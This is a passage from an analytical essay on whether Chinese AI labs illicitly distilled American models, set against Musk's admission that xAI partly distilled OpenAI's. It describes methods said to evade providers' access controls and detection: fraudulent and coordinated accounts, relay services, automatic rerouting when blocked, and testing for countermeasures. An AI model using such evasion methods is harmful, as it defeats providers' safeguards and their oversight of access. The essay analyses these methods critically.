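| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
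| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI models. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

The list cannot be right as written, because GPT-5 came out seven months after the DeepSeek model it is said to have helped train. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the period the agencies gave, since none of them had been released by mid-2025.

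On a charitable reading, the agencies may have listed every model that DeepSeek's accounts had queried up to late 2025 and attached that list to DeepSeek's two best-known products. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3, including V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December, and a model released in December could have trained on answers from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. The same sort of shortcut would explain why the agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2. MiniMax first released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, but it later released updated versions.

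On that reading, the agencies are probably right that DeepSeek distilled American models, but careless about which DeepSeek models benefited. The carelessness matters most for the original R1, which started the dispute. The list leaves only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini as models that R1 could have been distilled from. It doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 most resembled and that people suspected DeepSeek of copying.

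#### An open model on the list

The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly used. OpenAI released this small open-weight model in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it commercially and does not forbid training on its outputs. Moonshot could have downloaded it and run it on its own machines without opening an account, using a relay service or breaking any terms of use. Distilling the model this way would not be unauthorised, so it does not belong in a list of malicious acts.

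OpenAI keeps no log of what people do with a model on their own computers, so the entry presumably came from another source, perhaps a cloud provider, Moonshot's own documents or intelligence collection. That slightly strengthens the case for treating the advisory as independent evidence. The entry also suggests that the agencies were listing every American model Moonshot had used, whether or not the use was wrongful. The list includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and counts Google's image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana.

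The MiniMax entry similarly does not clearly separate using a model to write software from training another model on its answers. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and revise its own software. MiniMax was not entitled to do this, because Anthropic does not serve China, but programmers all over the world use Claude Code in this way.

#### "The core" and the $5.6 million

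The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the amount of traffic shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, but calling those answers the core also requires knowing what else went into its models. Toner, who had told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, thought distillation was unlikely to be even the primary reason that Chinese labs keep up.

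The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated in its V3 report that this covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people misread the figure as the cost of building a frontier model from nothing, and the agencies are right to correct them. But the agencies don't estimate what the distilled data was worth, and the misreading would be just as wrong if DeepSeek had never prompted OpenAI's models.

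The agencies were more careful about Beijing. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stressed that they alleged only that Beijing was "likely" aware of the distillation, not that it directed it. SecureWorld noted that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. Its summary also shows that much of the advisory overlaps with Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the relay networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Where the agencies repeat Anthropic, the two documents should count as one piece of evidence.

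None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. A company accused by three foreign security agencies has little to gain from arguing with them in the press, so their silence is not an admission. DeepSeek's replies to *Nature*'s reviewers remain the most substantial answer from any of the accused labs, though they were written a year before the advisory and addressed different allegations. No court has tested the accusations. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

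### What Chinese researchers have published

In November 2026, Reuters added evidence that outsiders can check. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. AsiaOne carried the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

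Some of the papers name both the teacher model and the student model. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In February 2026 researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working together on programming problems. They then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

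The most relevant paper came from Alibaba, which competes with OpenAI. In April 2025, its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. This is distillation even under the narrow definition. Because the account comes from Alibaba's own employees, it doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs or an intelligence agency's claims. It is also more specific than Musk's "partly", because the researchers said which models they used and what for.

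But the paper supports a much smaller accusation than the one Anthropic made against Alibaba a year later. It concerns smaller models and OpenAI's outputs, and does not establish that anyone used fraudulent accounts or that Alibaba's best models depended on the data. The researchers' openness is also evidence against a covert campaign, since people who thought they were stealing would probably not have published the method. Most likely, distillation in China ranges from ordinary published research to the hidden bulk collection that Anthropic describes, and the 300 documents mostly cover the published research.

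According to Reuters, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to Chinese labs short of computing power because they can get an American model's answer to a hard question once and reuse it in training as often as they like.

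In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages companies to distil models so that AI becomes cheap enough to use across Chinese industry, but it does not instruct them to distil American models. Because Beijing openly promotes distillation, it probably knows that its companies practise it. The only public evidence that officials knew about the fraudulent accounts is still the agencies' assessment that they "likely" did.

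## Three views of what the admission changes

Musk's testimony gave Chinese officials an obvious reply to these accusations, but they have made little use of it. China's Commerce Ministry answered the Americans in July and again in September 2026 without mentioning him. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published three weeks after he testified, accuses the Americans of double standards and quotes two of Musk's other remarks, but not his testimony.

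Commentators have been quicker to use the admission. *真相* ("The Truth", 2026), from the state-run China News Service (中国新闻网), gave "Musk's team training Grok" as an example of American companies distilling one another, which it called an open secret. It did not mention that Musk had admitted this under oath. DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted the exchange that ended in "partly" to show that distillation is standard in the industry.

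The fullest American defence of the accusations dates from March, and Toner testified to the Senate eight days before Musk's admission. The three positions below are therefore about distillation in general, and applying them to the admission requires some inference.

### "Nothing that matters has changed"

OpenAI, the White House and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* don't make exactly the same argument, but their strongest points fit together:

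1. Distillation is an ordinary technique and often a valuable one.
2. The Chinese labs carried it out covertly and on an industrial scale, using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round the American companies' restrictions.
3. Those labs are in a rival state, where commercial technology can pass to the army and the intelligence services, probably without the safeguards that the American companies built in.
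4. The US government has its own interest in preventing this, however American companies treat one another.

The accusers accept the first premise. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the post where it accused the three Chinese labs. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

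To dismiss Musk's admission, those who accuse the Chinese labs must also argue that xAI's conduct was different. His testimony is consistent with that, since he mentioned no fake accounts and gave no figures. xAI also differs in not being Chinese.

But press reports from June 2026 complicate the point about fraud. *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026), from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, relayed claims that xAI spent months training its programming models on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut off xAI's API access in January. According to the reports, xAI's engineers then kept collecting answers through personal accounts and intermediaries, including a service called Blackbox AI.

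If that is true, an American lab also evaded a ban to distil a rival. A defender of the White House could reply that some engineers using personal accounts differ from a network of 24,000 fake accounts, and that the reports are second-hand and concern Anthropic's model rather than OpenAI's. Both replies are fair, but the first implies that the American and Chinese cases differ in degree rather than in kind.

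A bigger difficulty is that the accusers have never complained only about fraud. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding, and Anthropic objected that competitors could acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. A lab in California that trains on OpenAI's answers saves time and money in the same way, so the admission does change this part of the complaint.

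Just Security argues that Chinese labs undermine American labs' business when they extract capabilities from American models and then give their own models away. American labs invest heavily in computing power and try to earn the money back from subscriptions and API fees, so the Chinese labs in effect subsidise the global AI market at the Americans' expense. A rival that sells its model does less damage to prices. But this only partly distinguishes xAI from the Chinese labs, because xAI competes for the same customers as OpenAI and has also given away older versions of Grok.

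The argument is stronger if it drops the complaint about free-riding and relies only on security. Just Security comes close to this when it writes that the case for government action does not depend on "any claim of commercial innocence" by American labs. The White House could easily adopt that position, but OpenAI would find it harder because it would be giving up its main commercial grievance.

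Musk's admission has not stopped OpenAI from accusing a Chinese lab of distillation. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, even as several US officials were alleging theft. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

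### "The practice is universal, and only the Chinese are called thieves"

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Commerce Ministry later developed a fuller reply, which it set out on 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, and again on 9 September, the day after the security agencies' advisory:

1. Distillation is a neutral technique by which AI models learn from one another, and companies all over the world use it.
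2. American companies use it too, including on Chinese models.
3. American officials nevertheless describe it as an attack when Chinese companies do it.
4. Condemning a common practice only when the Chinese engage in it is a double standard, and its purpose is to protect an American monopoly.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the September version in English. Outside the Chinese government, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has also called distillation a very common practice, according to China News Service. His company hosts open models from both countries, so a crackdown would hurt him, but he is well placed to know what developers do.

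An American official could object that the word "distillation" is used too broadly here. The fact that distillation is common does not excuse distilling a rival's model against its terms. China News Service blurs this distinction when it puts Google's distillation service beside Musk's training of Grok, because a company that offers such a service has agreed to the distillation.

The ministry could have cited Musk's admission here, because he said that his own company had distilled another AI company's models, which is the practice in dispute. Fudan's examples, Alpaca and Vicuna, are weaker for this purpose because they were university projects. The ministry instead stressed that American companies distil Chinese models, but the usual examples, such as those in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), involve companies building on open models that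 anyone may download.

The ministry also answers the charge of fraud. *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, gives the full Chinese text of the ministry's September statement. It includes a passage, missing from Xinhua's English report, in which the ministry complains that some American AI companies abuse their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry calls these *bawang tiaokuan* ("overlord clauses"), a common Chinese term for unfair conditions that a powerful business imposes on its customers. On this view, Chinese engineers had to use disguised accounts because the American companies had unfairly refused to serve them.

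That explains why the labs would disguise their accounts, but not why they would be entitled to distill the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers everywhere from using their services to build competing models, so a Chinese lab with an honest account would still have broken the terms by training a rival model on the answers. The ministry would have to argue that this ban is unfair as well. Musk's admission might help it make that case, because it suggests that at least one American lab did not feel bound by the ban.

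#### Denying it and defending it

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The center noted that the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that both countries distil widely. As the center describes them, the two claims are hard to reconcile.

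The ministry's wording is more careful than the translators' summary. In July it denied that Chinese companies *relied* on distillation, and in September that they did it on an "industrial scale". It could say without contradicting itself that Chinese labs distil about as much as everyone else. But it would then have to address Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges by three labs, and it has offered no figures of its own.

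The ministry's one factual argument in July was that Chinese models had followed American ones after an "extremely short interval" and that some already led the world, presumably meaning that there had been no time to copy. The other side draws the opposite conclusion from the timing. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the House's China committee that Chinese models had consistently trailed the American frontier, by about seven months on average, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

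Neither inference is strong. A short interval doesn't rule out distillation if MiniMax could redirect its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, as Anthropic says it did. A steady lag could equally come from a steady shortage of chips, or from Chinese labs reading American research and hiring people who know it.

#### Who applies the double standard

The ministry's complaint fits the US government much better than it fits the American companies. Anthropic had already cut off OpenAI and xAI when it publicly accused the three Chinese labs, so it doesn't object only to Chinese customers. The three security agencies, however, named six companies, all Chinese, and mentioned xAI only as a victim.

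Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quoted Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who accused Washington of habitually confusing commercial competition with national security. An American official could reasonably defend the agencies' silence about xAI by replying that they exist to deal with foreign threats, not contract disputes between two Californian companies, but that defence does not justify calling the same dispute theft when one of the companies is in Beijing.

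### "It is real, but it is a breach of contract and one boost among several"

Toner agrees with the White House that the distillation happened and with the Chinese that American politicians make too much of it. Her argument in Toner's written testimony runs roughly as follows:

1. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models to advance their own research.
2. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic concluded that this broke their terms of service because the aim was to build competing products, which makes it "a contractual violation".
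3. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it cannot be used to steal a whole model.
4. Several other causes of Chinese progress, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much.
5. Policy should therefore treat distillation as one threat among several to American companies' intellectual property.

On this view, Musk's admission is unsurprising. If xAI trained a competing model on answers obtained under OpenAI's terms, it committed the same kind of breach, and OpenAI can pursue xAI as it would any other customer. The admission is also no reason to think distillation matters more or less than Toner had estimated.

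China News Service reported that an American think-tank expert, whom it did not name, had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that a so-called distillation attack was essentially a breach of contract and not theft in the legal sense. If it meant Toner, whom it had quoted earlier in the same article, it left out part of her view. She did not write that distillation was not theft, and she suggested that using it to recreate a competitor's training data could "potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

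A supporter of the White House might say that "breach of contract" is too mild a term for what Anthropic described, because it involved setting up thousands of false accounts. Just Security suggests that prosecutors might do better with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, than with trade-secret charges, although it expects indictments of people in China to be hard to enforce. Toner could accept this without changing much, because the false accounts would be a separate wrong from distillation itself.

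Others object that she understates the role of distillation. Mahmood told the House committee that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distilling American models. But he conceded in the same testimony that it was hard to estimate how much the campaigns were speeding up Chinese AI, and it is difficult to see how he could know his first claim was true without knowing that.

The more careful accusers have moved closer to Toner's view on this point. Kratsios wrote in his April memo, as quoted by Asia Times, that models built through these campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by the same author as its March article, concedes that the public record does not yet show how much any particular lab relies on distillation. The author still wants sanctions, and so disagrees with Toner about policy though not about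 the evidence.

### Can labs that scraped the web complain?

A related charge is that American labs trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, so perhaps they cannot object when somebody trains on their models' output. This charge does not depend on xAI's conduct.

Musk made this charge in February 2026, two months before he testified. After Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs, he called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and asked, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

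He had some facts to draw on. Authors had brought a class action accusing Anthropic of downloading about 7 million pirated books from "shadow libraries", websites that distribute books without permission. According to Fudan University, a California court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. But the court let the claims about the pirated copies proceed, and that September Anthropic agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion, widely described as the largest known copyright settlement in the United States.

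The charge of hypocrisy proves little as a personal attack, since a company with pirated books on its servers can still be the victim of fraud. A better version of the argument starts from the labs' defense of their own training, which is that learning from published text is fair use. If that is right, it is hard to see why learning from the text their models write should be any worse. DSHR's Blog comes close to this argument when it says that AI companies are poorly placed to call the crawling of their servers illegal.

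The labs can answer that their complaint rests on contract, not copyright, because their customers promised not to train competing models. This answer only partly works, since the labs' own scraping may often have violated websites' terms of service, as Just Security admits.

Anthropic is in a rather better position than Musk's joke implies. The claims that led to its settlement were about how it had obtained the books, and the court had been much more sympathetic to the training itself. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its complaint against MiniMax, where it treats distillation as legitimate but objects to collecting the answers through fraudulent accounts. Holding both positions is consistent, but anyone who does so must accept that a lab that obtained the answers honestly did nothing seriously wrong by training on them.

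Just Security gives its own reply under the heading "The Hypocrisy Question". It points to the fraudulent accounts, the Chinese labs' location in an adversary nation, and the ability of American courts to hold American labs responsible for copyright infringement. The last point is a good one, since authors who sued Anthropic got a settlement, while OpenAI would struggle to collect anything from DeepSeek. Just Security's main argument is that the government may act to protect national security whatever one thinks of the companies.

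This reply does not help OpenAI against xAI. Both are American companies within reach of the same courts, and nobody suggests that xAI is a foreign adversary. Against xAI, OpenAI can rely only on its contract, and the comparison between xAI's distillation and OpenAI's own scraping is much closer.

### What a charge of inconsistency can prove

Even if xAI did exactly what OpenAI says DeepSeek did, that would not make DeepSeek innocent. A hypocrite's accusation can still be true, and similar behavior by an American competitor does not make Anthropic's logs less accurate.

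If anything, Musk's testimony counts slightly against the Chinese labs. He said that generally all the AI companies distil one another, and anyone who believes him should expect DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to do it too. Chinese commentators can cite him to argue that distillation is normal, but not that the Chinese labs did not do it. This may be one reason the Commerce Ministry, which wanted to make both arguments, left him out, though it may have preferred examples with Chinese victims.

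xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models does not make OpenAI's complaint to Congress about DeepSeek hypocritical, because OpenAI is the alleged victim in both cases. OpenAI would be inconsistent if it had secretly trained on rivals' answers itself, which Musk's testimony does not establish. However, OpenAI has treated the two cases differently. It complained to Congress about DeepSeek as a threat to the country, but raised xAI's conduct in public while defending itself in a lawsuit that Musk had brought.

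xAI is the company with the most to explain, since it forbade customers to distil Grok and, according to Mahmood, had accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. It could escape the inconsistency by treating distillation as ordinary competition, but it could not then call the Chinese labs thieves.

The US government's use of the word "theft" raises a similar problem. In July, three months after Musk's admission, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg of the State Department all accused Moonshot of intellectual property theft. If they think training on a rival's answers without permission is theft, they should have criticized xAI too. If they object to the fake accounts or the danger to national security, they can accuse Moonshot without accusing xAI, but they should state that objection instead.

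A penalty can also be unfair if it is applied inconsistently, even when the accusation is true. A government that punishes one company for something it ignores in another needs to identify a relevant difference between them. Officials have proposed such differences for the Chinese labs, and sanctions would be easier to justify if they were based on those differences rather than on distillation itself.

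Musk's admission is also evidence of what the industry considers normal. His word is poor evidence about other labs, but an admission by the head of a frontier lab is better evidence of common practice than a foreign ministry's assertion. It suggests that distilling rivals' models is common, though not that labs accept it. Labs seem to do it when they can and object when others do it to them. All the big American labs forbid it in their terms, and Anthropic has cut off two American competitors.

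The three views differ on whether xAI and the Chinese labs did the same thing, whether training on a rival's answers is theft, how much of a leading lab's advantage it transfers, and whether it endangers American security when a Chinese lab does it.

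## Whether xAI and the Chinese labs did the same thing

The American companies and agencies accusing the Chinese labs have published a lot about them and almost nothing about xAI. The table compares xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models with the allegations against the Chinese labs.

| | xAI and OpenAI's models | Chinese labs and American models | Evidence about the Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|
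| What they took | Nothing known, except that xAI used it in training | Answers, reasoning traces, grades, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Good for answers, since some Chinese researchers published what they did; otherwise unreleased logs |
| How much | Nothing known beyond "partly" | From a few thousand answers to tens of millions of exchanges | Mostly the American companies' own counts, which no outsider has checked |
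| How they got access | Nothing known | Fraudulent accounts, relay services, cloud providers, shared subscriptions | OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies agree, but partly repeat one another |
| What they concealed | Nothing known | Where they were, who they were, and how their accounts were connected | The same |
| Whose terms they broke | OpenAI's ban on developing competing models, if xAI had an account | Similar bans, and bans on customers in China | The terms are public, but the breaches are allegations |
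| For what product | Nothing known, though reporters inferred Grok | R1, V3, Kimi K2 and K3, M2, Step 4 and Qwen models | The agencies' claims, some with impossible dates |

Anthropic searched its logs for activity by Chinese labs and published what it found, but OpenAI has published no such account of xAI. xAI may therefore look better partly because nobody has investigated it in public.

Musk's sworn answer is credible but establishes very little. The allegations against the Chinese labs are far more specific, but they come from competitors and a rival government, and none were made under oath. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, takes the Chinese campaigns very seriously, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that the published counts are the providers' allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

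The Chinese labs also differed from one another in how much they are said to have distilled. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek's researchers had probably used only a few accounts in their first distillation of American models, to create a few thousand examples. (He cited DeepSeek's R1 paper, which does not say that the examples came from OpenAI.) If he is right, the episode that started the dispute was so small that the distillation Musk "partly" admitted to could have been just as large. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was thousands of times bigger than DeepSeek's.

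If using OpenAI's models to grade or filter training data counts against DeepSeek, it counts against xAI too, even if that is all Musk meant. It sounds milder than copying answers, but OpenAI has complained about it as well. According to Mahmood, OpenAI accused distillers in its letter to Congress of using its models to filter data and to stand in for human feedback. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who reported on the letter for Reuters, defined distillation as having an older model evaluate a newer model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also lists a form of grading among the methods of distillation.

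### Barred access and forbidden use

The accusations against the Chinese labs usually conflate two breaches: using a service you are barred from, and using a permitted service for a forbidden purpose.

Disguising one's location to use a chatbot and training a rival model on its answers are separate violations. A programmer in Hangzhou who hides his location to get ChatGPT's help with a bug commits only the first, while a California company that opens an account in its own name and trains a rival chatbot on the answers commits only the second. Anthropic says Alibaba committed both.

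The first breach depends on who the company is and where it operates, and the rules on this have changed:

- OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, although RTÉ notes that some people there reach it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Developers in China could often use the API in practice until July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking traffic from countries it does not support. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, went on serving some business customers in China.
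- Anthropic has not offered Claude in China either. In Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, the company extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever it operates. It gave distillation as one reason. A commentator quoted by TRT World called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.
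- Google leaves mainland China off the list of places where developers may use the Gemini API.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Anthropic's ownership rule. At that time, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could at least have argued that it was a customer in a permitted country. It could no longer argue this by the spring of 2026, when Alibaba's alleged campaign took place.

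xAI is an American company, and neither OpenAI's regional rules nor anything Musk said suggests that OpenAI had closed its service to xAI. So if xAI used an OpenAI account, it probably committed only the second breach.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has been in much the same position as xAI. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own language model. It had legitimate access through a licence from Microsoft. ByteDance said it had used the models to annotate training data early in the project and had removed that data around the middle of 2023. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account, but described its use as minimal. As far as anyone can tell, this case is closer to xAI's than anything in Anthropic's reports, so the line between the two kinds of breach does not simply follow nationality.

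SCSP's summary shows how easily people confuse unauthorised use with deceptive use. It calls authorisation "the key distinction", but describes its actual concern as systematic extraction that relies on deception or on getting round access controls. A company that trains a competing model through an account in its own name lacks authorisation but may have deceived nobody, except by accepting terms it meant to break. xAI probably belongs with the Chinese labs if the test is authorisation, but not if the test is deception or getting round access controls, unless it hid something.

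#### What the concealment proves

Concealment is the most striking difference between the two columns of the table, but the regional bans make some of it necessary. SCSP notes that the presence of a relay service does not prove that every customer is distilling.

The Chinese labs are also accused of hiding the *purpose* of their traffic. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests in coordinated bursts, apparently to increase throughput and avoid detection. Moonshot allegedly spread its work over hundreds of accounts of different types. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and tested the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. Someone who only wanted help from a chatbot would have little reason to do most of this.

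The agencies also report that MiniMax put instructions in its prompts telling Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, but they don't explain why. MiniMax may have wanted to train on the answers, since a model trained on text in which Claude names itself might also start calling itself Claude. If so, the instructions are evidence of forbidden use and are unrelated to evading a regional ban.

An American lab that distilled a rival's models on this scale would also have reason to hide it. If xAI had sent OpenAI millions of repetitive prompts from accounts in its own name, OpenAI would probably have noticed and closed them, at least in recent years. Heavy distillation by xAI would therefore suggest that xAI disguised it, that OpenAI tolerated it, or that it happened before OpenAI was looking for distillation. Light distillation would not have needed disguise. This slightly weakens the defence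 that the Chinese labs only did what xAI did, because the closer xAI came to their scale, the more likely it is that xAI also had something to conceal.

### Four other cases

If permission is what matters, the same technical procedure should be fine with permission and wrong without it. Several cases suggest that people in the field treat it roughly this way.

China's Commerce Ministry said in July that many American AI companies had used Chinese models for distillation. Chen and Li repeat the claim without naming any company, but Nvidia is a well-documented example. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and also releases models. In 2025 it published about 735,000 Python solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, for training other models to program. It also fine-tuned its own Llama-Nemotron models on R1's answers.

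This is distillation under even the narrowest definition. The collection contains almost five times as many answers as the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model, and said they could use it to train other models by distillation, so this use was allowed regardless of its scale.

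Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B is less permissive. It requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". A company that ignored this would be breaking a rule about distillation, although a much milder one than OpenAI's.

The Commerce Ministry can fairly cite Nvidia as evidence that distillation is an ordinary technique, but not as evidence of a double standard about unauthorised distillation. The example is more uncomfortable for American officials. If they are right that DeepSeek built R1 by illicitly distilling American models, then Nvidia trained its own models on R1's output, and nobody in Washington seems to have complained.

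The licence allows a Chinese lab to train on gpt-oss, just as it allows Moonshot's alleged use of gpt-oss-20b, and the lab needs no account. The lab can also read the models' full reasoning traces, which OpenAI mostly hides in its commercial products. It could therefore collect millions of traces from an OpenAI model without committing either breach.

xAI's Grok 2 makes a useful contrast. A Chinese lab can download it just as easily, but xAI's licence forbids training another general-purpose model on its outputs. A lab that did so would commit only the second breach, and would not have to deceive anybody.

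**Academics train on a few thousand answers.** In early 2025, researchers from Stanford University and elsewhere used Google's Gemini to generate reasoning and answers for about 59,000 questions. They selected 1,000 of these examples, fine-tuned a Qwen model on them, and published the data and the method. Google's ban on developing competing models has no exception for universities, though it is debatable whether a research model competes with Gemini.

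Nobody was deceived and few people minded, so in practice scale and purpose seem to decide whether this case is acceptable. The practice is tolerated more than permitted, and a company that wanted to forbid it could cite the same clause.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Reuters, 2026) describes a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project of similar size, which used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers published their work too. But OpenAI did not serve China, so unless somebody abroad collected the answers for them, they probably also used a service closed to them. That would be a real breach, but it seems a poor measure of how serious the distillation was. It would be strange to call one project ordinary science and the other an attack on the United States.

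**A model can pick up ChatGPT's text from the web by accident.** xAI gave this explanation for the Grok screenshot in 2023, and DeepSeek gave it for some of what V3 learned. The developer has promised OpenAI nothing about text on public pages, so collecting it by accident is not a breach of contract, however much it collects. The developer has also deceived nobody.

The case is less clear if the developer goes looking for the text. Vicuna, an academic chatbot from 2023, was trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website. This was deliberate distillation, but Vicuna's makers did not need to query OpenAI's models. Their case depends on whether they had accepted OpenAI's terms in some other way, and on how the website got the conversations.

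Mahmood treats V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT as a sign that DeepSeek's distillation was substantial. But a few thousand fine-tuning examples could produce this tendency as easily as web text could, and he estimates that DeepSeek used about that many at first.

### What evidence would settle the comparison

Based on what is now public, xAI probably used a rival's model for a forbidden purpose, which is one of the two things the Chinese labs are accused of. Musk's testimony does not show that xAI did the other, or that it worked on anything like the scale of MiniMax or Alibaba.

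OpenAI's records could show how xAI accessed OpenAI's models. If xAI used many coordinated accounts under other names, with prompts designed to extract the models' reasoning and timed to a Grok release, its conduct would closely resemble what Anthropic says the Chinese labs did. A few accounts in xAI's own name would suggest that it acted differently. Only xAI's training records would show whether it used the outputs to train Grok, in an abandoned experiment or only for grading. If OpenAI had agreed to the training, the two cases would not be comparable, though nobody has suggested that it did.

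xAI (2025) has supplied a standard of its own. In the risk management framework it published in August 2025, it said that it guards its models against "large-scale extraction and distillation of reasoning traces", because this reproduces advanced capabilities quickly and with far less computing power. Mahmood cited this document as proof that xAI had accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, but the passage names no country or company, so it does not support him. It does show what xAI itself considered dangerous eight months before Musk testified. If xAI's records turned out to contain a large collection of OpenAI's reasoning traces, it would have done to OpenAI exactly what it was trying to stop others doing to Grok.

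The most damaging evidence against xAI might concern Anthropic rather than OpenAI. According to press reports, xAI's engineers kept collecting Claude's answers after Anthropic cut the company off. If Anthropic confirms this from its logs, xAI committed both breaches against Anthropic, whatever Musk meant by "partly", and would differ from the Chinese labs only in scale and nationality.

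## Whether training on a rival's answers is theft

American officials have accused Chinese labs of theft more confidently in public than in private. In September 2026 they said the companies had copied American labs' intellectual property, according to Rozen and Vicens' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026). But when Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, they warned only that some of the data collection could amount to intellectual-property theft, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne carried in November. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters itself wrote that distillation "is not illegal".

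That is true of distillation in general, but the law on unauthorised distillation is much less clear, and no American court appears to have ruled on it.

### What the owner loses

Theft normally deprives the owner of something. Anthropic still had Claude after the 28.8 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, and somebody had presumably paid for many of them. But when a rival distills its model, a lab may no longer be the only company selling a particular ability, and it may lose some of the revenue that came with that position.

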